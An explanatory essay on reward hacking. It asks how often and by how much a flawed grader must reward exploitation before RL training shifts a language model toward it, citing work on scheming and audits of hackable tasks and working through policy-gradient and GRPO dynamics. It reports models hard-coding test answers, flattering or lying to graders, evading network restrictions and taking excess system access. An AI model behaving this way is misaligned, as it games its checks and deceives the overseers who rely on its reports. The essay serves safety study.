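# How large a reward advantage must be to push training away from models that pursue the intended goal

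## Why would training favour a model that exploits the reward signal?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. AI companies use it to turn language models, which begin as predictors of text, into assistants that write software and work through long tasks on their own.

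Engineers call the score the reward. It measures what the developers want, but the measurement can be wrong, and a model can then sometimes earn more reward by exploiting the error than by doing the job. AI researchers usually call this reward hacking. *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), compares the problem to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter.

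A model can get more reward by exploiting a flawed measurement. It is less clear how large this advantage must be before the finished model exploits the flaw routinely, and that depends on how training works.

### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. By the time reinforcement learning starts, the model has learned from a huge body of human writing, so it can approach a task in many ways, some likely and some very unlikely.

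Training then repeats a three-step loop millions or billions of times. As AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2021) describes it, each pass gives the model an example of the task, scores its performance numerically, and adjusts the connections inside the network to raise the score it would have earned.

Suppose a user tells a coding assistant that a leap-year function wrongly treats 2000 as an ordinary year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that those divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. Five automatic tests check the assistant's work, but one wrongly requires the function to count 1900 as a leap year. An assistant that only corrects the rule passes four tests, while one that also adds a line saying "if the year is 1900, answer yes" passes all five.

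Suppose the training procedure samples eight attempts at this task and two of them contain the extra line. Those two score higher, so the update makes them more likely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) explains that the basic methods reinforce each action according to the reward that comes after it, and that language-model training normally gives a single reward at the end. Every token in an attempt therefore gets the same credit, and nothing singles out the extra line as the reason for the higher score. But the repair is in all eight attempts and the line is only in the two that scored highest, so when the procedure scores attempts against one another, it reinforces the line but not, on balance, the repair.

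If none of the eight attempts had contained the extra line, this round of training would not have encouraged it, because reward can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces.

An episode, or rollout, is one attempt, from prompt to reward. The grader is whatever assigns the reward, and may be a person, a second network that predicts people's ratings, an AI judge or a test suite like the one above. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so an assistant that is rewarded for writing code and then separately for checking it has gone through two episodes in one conversation.

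### Two models that mostly look the same

An *intended-goal model* tries to do what its developers want, even when something else would earn more reward. On the leap-year task, it repairs the rule, leaves the fifth test failing and tells the user that the test is wrong. A *signal-exploiting model* does whatever the signal rewards, even when the developers want something else, so on the same task it adds the line about 1900.

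If all five tests were sound, the two models would write the same code and earn the same reward. Training can favour one over the other only in episodes where the behaviour that earns the most reward differs from the intended behaviour.

Words like "tries" and "goal" are shorthand here for regularities in what a model does. Nobody can identify an exploit from the output alone. One definition in *Confusion around the term reward hacking* treats an exploit as a relation between the model, the reward function that trained it, and the reward function the developers intended. For example, an extra line of code that treats 1900 as a leap year is correct if the user needs to match an old spreadsheet program that does the same.

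The distinction comes from an analogy by Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, judging the candidates only by how they behave in a trial. Some are Saints, who want to look after the child's interests. Others are Sycophants, who do whatever wins the child's approval in the short term, or Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. All three types can do well in the trial, and the child can't tell them apart.

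Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sorted the candidate models more finely, by whether a model understands the process that rewards it and aims to do well in that process. He calls this training-gaming.

| Carlsmith's class | What the model pursues | What it does about the 1900 test |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal training-gamer | Reward on the episode, for its own sake | Adds the line |
| Schemer | Power later on, with reward as the means | Adds the line, so long as reward serves the plan |
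| Training saint | Whatever the reward process rewards | Adds the line, if that thing is passing tests |
| Misgeneralized non-training-gamer | Some other goal that happened to go along with reward | Depends on the goal |

A training saint pursues what Carlsmith calls the specified goal, meaning the thing the training process rewards, though he admits that the line between that thing and the process itself quickly gets blurry. If the process rewards passing tests, a training saint's goal is for tests to pass, and it will special-case 1900 without considering reward, even though the developers wanted a correct calendar. So a training saint is an intended-goal model only where the developers reward exactly what they intended. Otherwise it belongs with the signal-exploiting models.

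The models in the first three rows of the table would behave very differently after training, and Carlsmith mostly worries about the second. During training, though, all three can get the same reward on the leap-year task, and they all outscore the model that leaves the test failing.

### Honesty can at best tie

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Cotra imagines a company that trains one very capable model on human feedback across many kinds of task. The human evaluators are sometimes mistaken. When they are mistaken and the model has the right answer, it earns more reward by telling them what they already believe than by being honest. Better evaluators would help, but the model would still earn more by exploiting their remaining errors.

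A strategy of always being honest can at best earn as much reward as a strategy of being honest except when lying would earn more. Cotra argues that the two tie only if the training data contains no situation in which the model could realise that lying would earn more reward. If there are even a few such situations, the second strategy earns more.

Some people have replied that honesty may come naturally enough to a network to survive even if it earns somewhat less reward. Cotra doesn't find this persuasive. She thinks it would be "dangerous and brittle" to count on training that is powerful enough to produce a transformative model but too weak to dislodge good behaviour that predictably earns less reward.

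Cotra argues convincingly that exploiting the reward signal scores higher than pursuing the intended goal. The argument is much less informative about what training will produce, because it compares the two strategies at their best and leaves out the size of the difference. Exploitation is the top-scoring strategy whether it earns extra reward in a few of every thousand episodes or a few of every hundred million, but it would be surprising if both rates had the same effect on a model that trains for a limited time.

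### Selection, with a handicap

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a framework in which the size of the reward difference can matter. It starts from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence its behaviour, such as a circuit that makes a robot reach for trash when trash is in view. A pattern has influence to the extent that the model would act differently without it. Reinforcement learning increases or decreases that influence according to the rewards that follow the behaviour. We should therefore expect a finished model to have the patterns that cause behaviour which gets those patterns selected.

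Their worked example is also a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings. An agent motivated to pass the correct tests earns a fairly high reward, but one motivated to pass the erroneous tests too, and to score well with the reward model, earns more.

Models with quite different motivations can earn the maximum reward. A model might pursue reward itself or something close to it, or it might be a schemer. It might also have what Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, a collection of narrower drives that together produce top-scoring behaviour. For example, an assistant could do what its developers want nearly everywhere but habitually special-case any test that won't pass. They mention an experimental Anthropic model that is motivated to reward hack when it writes code but behaves well in chat. Real models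 can fall anywhere between purely pursuing the intended goal and purely exploiting the reward signal, and training changes how much influence each motivation has.

In this framework, motivations that match the developers' intent are "generally not maximally fit" when the reward is flawed. Mallen and Shlegeris consider such motivations less likely for this reason, but don't rule them out. They draw a rough analogy to Bayesian inference, which multiplies prior odds by the strength of the evidence. Reward corresponds to the evidence, and the prior is everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others, including habits from the model's earlier training on text.

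In a made-up example, the odds before reinforcement learning are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the intended pattern, and each stretch of training multiplies the odds of the exploiting pattern by 50. The intended pattern still leads by 20 to 1 after the first stretch, but the exploiting pattern leads by 2.5 to 1 after the second. The flaw in the reward and the training pressure are the same throughout, so which pattern leads depends on when training stops.

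Mallen and Shlegeris point out that the analogy is loose in one respect, because habits from pretraining wear away as reinforcement learning goes on, while some other biases don't. They also think many current models finish training without learning certain hacks that would have been rewarded, simply because the models never tried them. Order matters too, since a model that gets caught in a crude hack early on may never try a subtler version that would have gone undetected. They concede that their framework won't predict much if histories like that decide most of the outcome.

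They raise a further complication in a footnote. Suppose the assistant refuses to hard-code the answer to a faulty test and loses reward for it. Training might make the assistant care about passing tests, or it might leave the assistant's aims alone and teach it, falsely, that developers want hard-coded answers. The code looks the same in both cases, but an assistant with the false belief might stop hard-coding answers if someone convinced it that developers don't want them.

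### Reward is not the optimization target

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued since 2022 that reward shapes a model by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. He thinks people are therefore wrong to conclude from selection that a trained model must end up wanting reward. Reward for the 1900 line might strengthen something like "when one input keeps failing, handle that input separately", which doesn't refer to reward at all. Similarly, evolution selected for surviving offspring but, as Cotra notes, produced people who care about friendship and careers and mostly don't try to have as many children as they can.

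Turner (2025), in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, distinguishes two behaviours that are both called reward hacking: finding an unintended solution to the task, and pursuing the reward number for its own sake. Models often do the first, and when they began to hard-code test answers, many readers thought this refuted the claim that reward is not the optimization target. Turner sees little evidence of the second. He points to an Anthropic experiment that tried to nudge its model Claude, step by step, into rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials.

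Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. A commenter on his post goes further and suggests that OpenAI's o3 already "wants" to solve the task in some weak sense, where "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people meant. But the commenter doubts that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could.

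Turner seems right that "training selects for reward" does not imply "the model wants reward", but the leap-year problem doesn't depend on that inference. *Physics of RL* (2026), which builds a toy mathematical model of selection, notes that a model can learn high-reward actions without representing reward, in the extreme case by memorising a table of good actions for every training environment. The extra line passes the fifth test whether it comes from a habit or from a calculation about the grader, and the update strengthens it either way. The motive doesn't affect this attempt's score, though it matters a great deal for what the model does later in situations that training never covered.

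If anything, the size of the reward advantage matters more on Turner's account, in which training makes many small adjustments to whatever the model happened to try. Training can end before a small advantage has had much effect, or the model may never try the exploit at all. Size would matter less if training pulled every model towards maximum reward, because it would then get there eventually, however small the advantage.

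Whether training favours a model that exploits the reward signal depends on how often the model faces cases like the leap-year assistant's, where exploiting the signal and doing the job earn different rewards, and on how much more the exploit earns in those cases. It also depends on how long training amplifies the difference, and on how strongly chance, the model's initial habits, and graders who notice the line about 1900 counteract it.

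## In how many episodes do the two models differ, and by how much?

Suppose a developer could run an intended-goal model and a signal-exploiting model side by side on every training task, with rewards between 0 and 1. In many episodes the two would do the same thing and earn the same reward. The *divergence rate*, written *f*, is the share of episodes in which they act differently and earn different rewards. The *per-episode gap*, *d*, is the extra reward that the signal-exploiting model can expect in one of those episodes. Multiplying the two gives its extra reward averaged over all episodes:

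average advantage = *f* × *d*

The signal-exploiting model can have the same average advantage in very different kinds of training. In 1,000 coding episodes, 20 might contain a loophole worth an extra half point. The signal-exploiting model then finishes 10 points ahead, and its average advantage is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. In 1,000 chat episodes, the grader might add 0.01 to every flattering answer. If the signal-exploiting model flatters in every episode, it again finishes 10 points ahead, so its average advantage is also 0.01. Later sections explain why training responds differently to the two cases.

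### What makes an episode diverge

The two models can earn different rewards only where the grader makes a mistake. In the leap-year task, one test rejected correct work. Tests can also accept wrong work, and *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) gives many examples. In one, a wrong program passed even though its security setting for untrusted arguments rejected only the two arguments in the tests.

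A mistake has no effect if the model never finds it. The model can find it without reasoning about the grader, for example through a habit of special-casing difficult inputs, but it has to apply that habit in episodes that contain the mistake. A commenter on the blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that developers therefore don't need to remove every flaw, provided that models can't tell which episodes have one and that attempts to cheat are usually punished.

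The exploit also has to earn more reward than an honest attempt would. When a bug is small, the easiest way to pass the tests may be to fix it. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to pass the tests for a set of software bugs without fixing the bugs. When the model hadn't seen the correct fix, 31% of its passing answers were the correct fix anyway.

### Harder tasks have wider gaps

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the task has a loophole that always passes. Exploiting it earns 0.1 more reward on average if the honest model solves the task 90% of the time, and 0.9 more if the honest model solves it only 10% of the time. In general, the gap is the exploit's chance of passing minus the honest attempt's chance, before any penalties.

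The size of the gap also depends on the scoring rule. The honest assistant in the leap-year example passes four tests out of five. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, it earns 0.8 and the gap is 0.2. If the reward is 1 for passing all five tests and 0 otherwise, it earns 0 and the gap is 1.

Models' behaviour fits this pattern. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. Anthropic deliberately trained one model on tasks with known loopholes. That model's cheating rate rose from 37% to 97% when the task was impossible, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. An honest attempt at an impossible task earns no reward, so the advantage of a working exploit is the whole reward it earns. These results don't prove that the models learned the size of the reward gap, because a model may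 run out of honest ideas sooner on a hard task.

The gap also changes during training. As a model gets better at a task, its honest attempts pass more often, so exploiting the loophole adds less reward. But once every attempt passes, the model learns little from the task, so developers have reason to replace it with a harder one, where a loophole would add more.

Exploiting can lose reward, which reduces the gap. Suppose someone catches the exploit one time in ten, and the model then loses a point instead of gaining one. The exploit's expected reward falls from 1 to 0.8. On the task that honest attempts pass 10% of the time, that is still 0.7 more than an honest attempt's expected reward. On the task that they pass 90% of the time, it is 0.1 less, so a model that maximizes reward would do the honest work, and the episode would no longer count towards *f*.

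Searching for loopholes can lower a model's reward even in episodes that have none. If training deducts reward for long reasoning, and the search leads to a deduction of 0.01 per episode, the deductions cancel the advantage of a model that gains half a point in 2% of episodes. Flattery doesn't take much searching, so the deduction would barely affect a model that gains 0.01 from flattery in every episode.

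### How often do human graders punish honesty?

Cotra's argument that an honest model can at best tie on reward requires only that lying sometimes earns more. She also makes a stronger claim in her 2022 essay, that human evaluators' biases and knowledge gaps will regularly make an honest answer score worse than a dishonest one. In the *Appendices* on the blog Cold Takes, she considers several ways to prevent this and argues that none would make complete honesty the top-scoring strategy.

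Developers could use better-informed graders. For example, a model might answer questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, while people who know better score its honesty. Cotra agrees that this would stop some kinds of deception, but a capable model could act as though the best panel the developers can assemble were always grading it. She imagines the Catholic Church training an AI in the 1400s. Even with the brightest scholars of the age as graders, complete honesty would not have been the AI's best strategy.

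Developers could also require the model to justify its claims. Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where people can easily check an argument, and much less well in policy or economics. Developers could also use many graders with different biases and hope that the errors cancel out. She thinks models might often behave more honestly when it is harder to tell who is grading them, but they could still pick up clues about the grader, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone.

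Cotra makes a good case that *f* stays above zero when people do the grading, but she doesn't show that it is large, and she accepts that these measures would remove some of the cases. In a made-up example, people grade 40% of episodes and misjudge 5% of those, and in half of the misjudged episodes the model both knows better and can guess what the graders want to hear. Then *f* is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1%. Better graders who misjudge only 1% of episodes would lower *f* to 0.2%. More knowledgeable models would raise it again, because they would know better in more of the misjudged episodes.

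Cotra's examples range from small, frequent gains to large, rare ones. If nearly everyone likes flattery, it could earn a little extra reward in almost every episode that a person grades. A model could also gain a lot of reward in a single episode by breaking into the software that records its scores and giving itself full marks. She considers this more speculative and says such opportunities may be quite rare.

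### How many coding tasks have loopholes?

Automatic tests are easier to study than human opinions, because a researcher can run a wrong program and see whether it passes. Rajan did this with SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs that each come with tests and a reference fix. An AI model tried to write changes that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran the passing changes alongside the reference fix on a range of inputs, and counted a task as hackable if any passing change behaved differently from the fix.

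| Attacker | Hackable tasks, out of 49 | Tasks where the difference showed on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the start of the reference fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown the start of the reference fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is stricter because a change can differ from the reference fix and still be a good solution. In a second collection, R2E-Gym, between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks were hackable. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, put the SWE-bench figure at 28.6%, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites it as finding that 25 to 28.5% of tasks accept a wrong solution. Rajan has since lowered the SWE-bench figure because, on three of the 14 tasks counted as hackable, the attacker had passed only by submitting the correct fix.

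The sample is small and comes from only two software projects, but other audits have found similar rates. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. The models found exploits in 22% of the tasks, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test of AI agents.

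Repairing benchmark tasks reduces exploits, but not always by enough. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, and Rajan still found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks from the new version. In Terminal-Bench 4.1, the same kind of attack worked on only 2 of 62 tasks.

### Why the share of faulty tasks is not *f*

If training uses every task equally often, *f* can't be higher than the share of tasks with a faulty grader, because the two models earn the same reward on all the others. It can easily be lower, because a model in training has to find the exploit by chance or work it out, and on many faulty tasks it may never do so. The attackers in these audits were told to cheat, and some had seen part of the answer. In Rajan's audit, the stronger attacker found more than twice as many hackable tasks as the weaker one with the same tests, so *f*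 depends on the model as well as the grader.

The true number of loopholes can also exceed an audit's count, since an attacker can miss some that a later model finds. These audits looked for wrong work that passes, whereas the leap-year problem comes from a test that fails correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that rejected some correct solutions. Such a test gives the two models different rewards only if some other behaviour would pass it.

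Rajan also collected figures on what models do without instructions to cheat. Developers have released large sets of coding attempts for training other models, keeping only those that passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of 873 attempts in one set to be wrong fixes, 5.4% of 485 in another, and 2.3% of 384 in a third. Among 1,344 passing answers from five top models on a public leaderboard, the figure was 0.9%.

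These numbers come closer to *f*, but they don't measure it exactly. One wrong fix detected the random numbers that the tests used and looked up the answers in a stored table, which is clearly an exploit. Another left part of a list unshuffled, which could be an honest mistake that an intended-goal model would make too, so the numbers may be too high. They may also be too low, because a model that looked for loopholes would find some that these models missed. For public coding tasks, *f* for a capable exploiter is probably between a few percent and a few tens of percent.

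The same audit gives a rough idea of *d*. Across 134 AI systems, the average pass rate was 63.5% on the 28 tasks that the stronger attacker could hack in its first run, and 25.7% on the others. The loopholes were mostly in tasks that models could often pass anyway. An exploit that always worked would gain about 0.37 on each hackable task, or about 0.2 averaged over all 49 tasks. Some of the recorded passes may have been wrong, which would make the true gap a little wider. But an advantage of 0.2 would require a model to find and use every one of these loopholes, so a real model's advantage would probably be much smaller.

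### What the AI companies report

AI companies train on private collections of tasks and have published only scattered figures about them. They call each task, with its tools and grader, an environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It returned the flagged environments to training only after fixing them. The 10% includes faults that no model could exploit, such as a task that nothing can pass, but leaves out faults that nobody noticed. Anthropic admits that some faults still slip through and that its staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

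OpenAI hasn't given a comparable percentage. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company saying it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some can still get through.

Figures for individual exploits are much lower. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an automated review of several hundred thousand records from the model's training. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download material that would let it shortcut the task, and it succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2%, it gave itself more access to the computer than the task allowed. Anthropic notes that the model rarely tried the network exploit even where it could have worked and helped, so opportunities were more common than attempts. About one attempt in five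 succeeded, which also makes the expected gain much smaller than if the exploit always worked.

Rates can be far higher in the riskiest environments. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June system card reports that in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading, with 6% actively exploitative. Those percentages would be lower across all of training, since most environments presumably carry less risk.

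Small gains available in many episodes are harder to count. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model was adding excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the company discarded three days of training partly for that reason. These disclaimers might earn only a little extra reward each time, but a model could add them to almost any answer that this reward scores.

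Reward gaps from different kinds of episode add up only if the same disposition can exploit all of them. A model that only has a habit of special-casing failed tests gains nothing from a grader who likes flattery, but a model with a general drive to satisfy graders could gain from both. Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) found something close to such a drive when they trained an Anthropic model on 80 environments with known loopholes. In simulated tests, the model took many different harmful actions to satisfy a grader or raise its score, but it appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader and nothing to gain from misbehaving.

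## How does a reward gap turn into a change in behaviour?

Suppose a model trains only on the leap-year task and can do one of two things: repair the rule honestly, or repair it and add the line about 1900. At first it adds the line in 1 attempt out of 10,000. Adding the line always earns a reward of 1 and the honest repair always earns 0, so the gap *d* is 1. The time it takes for the model to start adding the line in half its attempts depends heavily on how the algorithm turns reward into an update. Under three standard update rules, these times are in a ratio of roughly 9 to 200 to 10,000.

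The calculations in this section are illustrations, since no company trains a model on one task with two possible answers. They show why the same reward gap can matter a great deal in one training run and hardly at all in another, but they can't be used to predict when a real model will start to cheat.

### From reward to update

A network doesn't store the probability of an exploit directly. It computes a number called a logit for each option, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. With only two options, all that matters is the difference between the two logits, *z*. The probability of the exploit is

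*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

so *p* is one half when *z* is 0, and 1 in 10,000 when *z* is about −9.2.

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes most reinforcement learning on language models, move *z* in whichever direction raises the average reward. Here the average reward is the honest reward plus *d* × *p*. A small increase in *z* raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, so it raises the average reward by *d* × *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. The method multiplies this slope by the learning rate, *η* (eta), which sets the size of each step:

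change in *z* per step = *η* *d* *p*(1 − *p*)

Converting the change in *z* back into a change in probability brings in the same factor again:

change in *p* per step = *η* *d* [*p*(1 − *p*)]²

While the exploit is rare, 1 − *p* is nearly 1, so growth is proportional to *p* squared. One factor of *p* arises because reward can strengthen the exploit only when the model tries it, which it rarely does. The other arises because a given change in *z* moves a probability near 0 much less than one near 0.5.

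Evolutionary theorists use a similar equation with one factor fewer. In replicator dynamics, a type's share of a population grows in proportion to its current share and to its advantage over the population average. The exploit's advantage over the average attempt is *d*(1 − *p*), which gives

change in *p* per step = *η* *d* *p*(1 − *p*)

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared the two rules and attributed the slowness of policy gradients when a good action has become rare to the extra factor. They removed the factor with a one-line change to the algorithm, which makes the update skip the formula that turns logits into probabilities. The natural gradient also leads to the replicator rule. It measures the size of a step by how much the model's behaviour changes, whereas the ordinary gradient uses how much the logits change.

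Under the replicator rule, every step multiplies the odds of the exploit by the same factor. This matches Mallen and Shlegeris's rough analogy with Bayesian inference, in which each stretch of training could multiply the odds by 50. The plain gradient fits the analogy badly because its multiplier depends on how common the exploit already is, and stays very close to 1 while the exploit is rare.

### Scoring attempts against one another

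Much of today's training on automatically checked tasks uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at the same prompt. To get each attempt's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread. The update strengthens or weakens each attempt in proportion to its advantage.

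Subtracting the average makes no difference to the gap between the two behaviours. Dividing by the spread, σ, turns a gap of *d* into a gap of *d*/σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the resulting law of motion for correct and incorrect answers, because they wanted to know how much grader error training can tolerate. Applied to an exploit that earns more than honest work, it becomes

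change in *p* per step = *η* (*d*/σ) [*p*(1 − *p*)]²

If only the exploit makes the rewards differ, then σ equals *d* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The gap appears above and below the line and cancels:

change in *p* per step = *η* [*p*(1 − *p*)]^1.5

The size of the reward gap has dropped out of the equation.

### Why the starting rate matters so differently

Adding up these changes from the starting rate *p0* to one half gives the takeover time. When *p0* is small, this time is about ln(1/*p0*)/(*ηd*) for the replicator rule, 1/(*p0* *ηd*) for the plain gradient, and 2/(*η*√*p0*) for the group-normalised rule. The table gives the times in multiples of 1/*η*, with a reward gap of 1 in every column but the last. In the group-normalised rows, the exploit is the only source of reward differences.

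| Update rule | Start at 1 in 100 | Start at 1 in 10,000 | Start at 1 in a million | Start at 1 in 10,000, gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 4.6 | 9.2 | 14 | 920 |
| Plain gradient | 110 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Group-normalised, very large groups | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Group-normalised, groups of 16 | 33 | 2,600 | 260,000 | 2,600 |

Real training changes billions of weights that all affect the logits, so the *η* in these formulas isn't the learning rate set in a real run. Comparing the rows with each other is safer than reading them as step counts.

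Making the exploit a hundred times rarer adds about 4.6/*η* to the replicator time, because each step multiplies the odds and a rarer exploit needs only a few more steps. Under the plain gradient, the same change makes the wait about a hundred times longer. The initial rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 takes about 90% of that wait. A developer who looked at a few hundred attempts during that rise would probably see no exploits, and then would see them become common fairly quickly.

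Group normalisation strengthens the push towards rare exploits because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when few attempts succeed. If 1 attempt in 10,000 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing, the standard deviation is about 0.01, so the successful attempt gets about 100 times the push it would get from the plain gradient. This boost shrinks as the exploit spreads, so the total time it takes to spread falls about fiftyfold.

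Real groups are much too small for that. In a group of 16, a lone exploit can be at most 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and at the start only about one group in 625 contains an exploit. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact average update for groups of any size when rewards are right-or-wrong. The formula implies a takeover time of about 2,600/*η* in groups of 16. That is about a quarter of the plain-gradient time, but it again grows in proportion to how rare the exploit is.

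A small reward gap can therefore change behaviour faster than a large one if the behaviour it favours starts out more common. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its answers and gains 0.01 extra reward when it does, and hard-codes a test in 1 attempt out of 10,000 and gains 0.5. Under the plain gradient, flattery reaches half of all answers after about 1,300/*η* updates. Hard-coding takes about 20,000/*η* updates to reach half of attempts, even counting only updates on tasks where it works.

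Starting rates also matter when exploits earn the same reward. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that, under the plain gradient, when several behaviours tie for the highest reward, the ones that start more common grow faster relative to the others. So a model may end up with the exploit it tried most often at first.

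### When a gap of 0.01 pushes as hard as a gap of 1

In the leap-year task, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward gap. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, two add the line about 1900 and pass all five tests, while six do only the honest repair and pass four. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, the exploits earn 1 and the honest repairs earn 0.8. The average is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so each exploit's advantage is 0.15/0.087, or about 1.7. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each exploit's advantage is 0.75/0.43, also about 1.7. The update is the same even though the gap has grown from 0.2 to 1, and it would still be the same if the gap were only 0.01.

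The extreme case is a group of two, where normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The better attempt gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one gets −1, however close their rewards are.

Training experiments have produced this effect with small, deliberately chosen reward terms. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1, and longer answers, right or wrong, lost up to 0.3. When every attempt in a group was wrong, the shortest one scored best, and dividing by the standard deviation turned that small difference into a full-sized advantage. In 40 training steps, accuracy fell from about 72% to an average of 8% over four runs, and the model's answers shrank to a few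 tokens. Cutting the maximum penalty to 0.1 didn't prevent the collapse. Without the division, accuracy ended at 72%, though Yu reports only a single run.

In Yu's example of a typical group of failures, the shaped rewards might run from −0.30 to −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Dividing by that standard deviation gives advantages of up to about ±1.4. Without the division, they reach only about ±0.12, compared with about ±0.7 in a group with both right and wrong answers.

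A second experiment varied the size of the extra reward tenfold. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained models to do household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a small extra reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. Wang scaled this reward by 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. The advantages were about the same size at all three settings, and the success rate fell to 1% or less each time. A model trained without the extra reward succeeded in about 50% of tasks, as did one trained with the extra reward but without dividing advantages by the standard deviation.

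The experiments agree on the mechanism, but a full-strength push in training doesn't always do severe damage. When Yu reversed the length rule so that the longest wrong answer scored best, accuracy held up for all 40 steps. A model can pad its answer to a mathematics problem and still be right, but it usually can't if it answers in one token. Wang also tried adding a random reward with the same variance, which the model could not earn on purpose, and performance fell but never to zero. A small reward gap seems most dangerous when the model can reliably earn the extra reward and doing so interferes with the task.

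The same thing can happen without anyone adding a special reward term. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied image generators whose grader gave nearly identical scores to similar pictures. Normalisation magnified the tiny differences, and the generators drifted towards oversaturated or unnaturally dark images while their scores kept rising.

Developers can leave out the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed this for a different reason, because the division gives some questions more weight than others. When one attempt in a group earns 1 and the rest earn 0, leaving out the division shrinks the successful attempt's advantage nearly threefold in a group of eight, and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If the gap is only 0.01, the advantage in a group of eight shrinks about 300-fold.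 A developer could compensate for the smaller updates by raising the learning rate, but a gap of 0.01 would still push a hundred times less than a gap of 1.

### Honest successes dilute the push

The gap cancels only if nothing else makes rewards vary within the group. Rewards usually vary for other reasons too, because some honest attempts succeed and others fail. The effect then depends on how large the gap is relative to that other variation.

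Suppose the exploit always passes and an honest attempt passes with some fixed probability. Honest successes then narrow the reward gap and change the standard deviation it is divided by. The table applies Rad and colleagues' law to very large groups, again starting from 1 in 10,000.

| Honest attempts that pass | Gap *d* | Standard deviation at the start | Gap divided by standard deviation | Takeover time |
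|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 200/*η* |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000/*η* |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 3,400/*η* |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10,000/*η* |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 30,000/*η* |

Raising the honest success rate from 0 to 50% makes the takeover time fifty times as long. This halves the reward gap, which would only double the time on its own. The rest of the increase occurs because the exploit is no longer compared almost entirely with failures. The increase is smaller in groups of 16, from about 2,600/*η* to about 10,000/*η*.

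So hard tasks favour exploits twice over: the gap is wide, and there are few honest successes to dilute the push.

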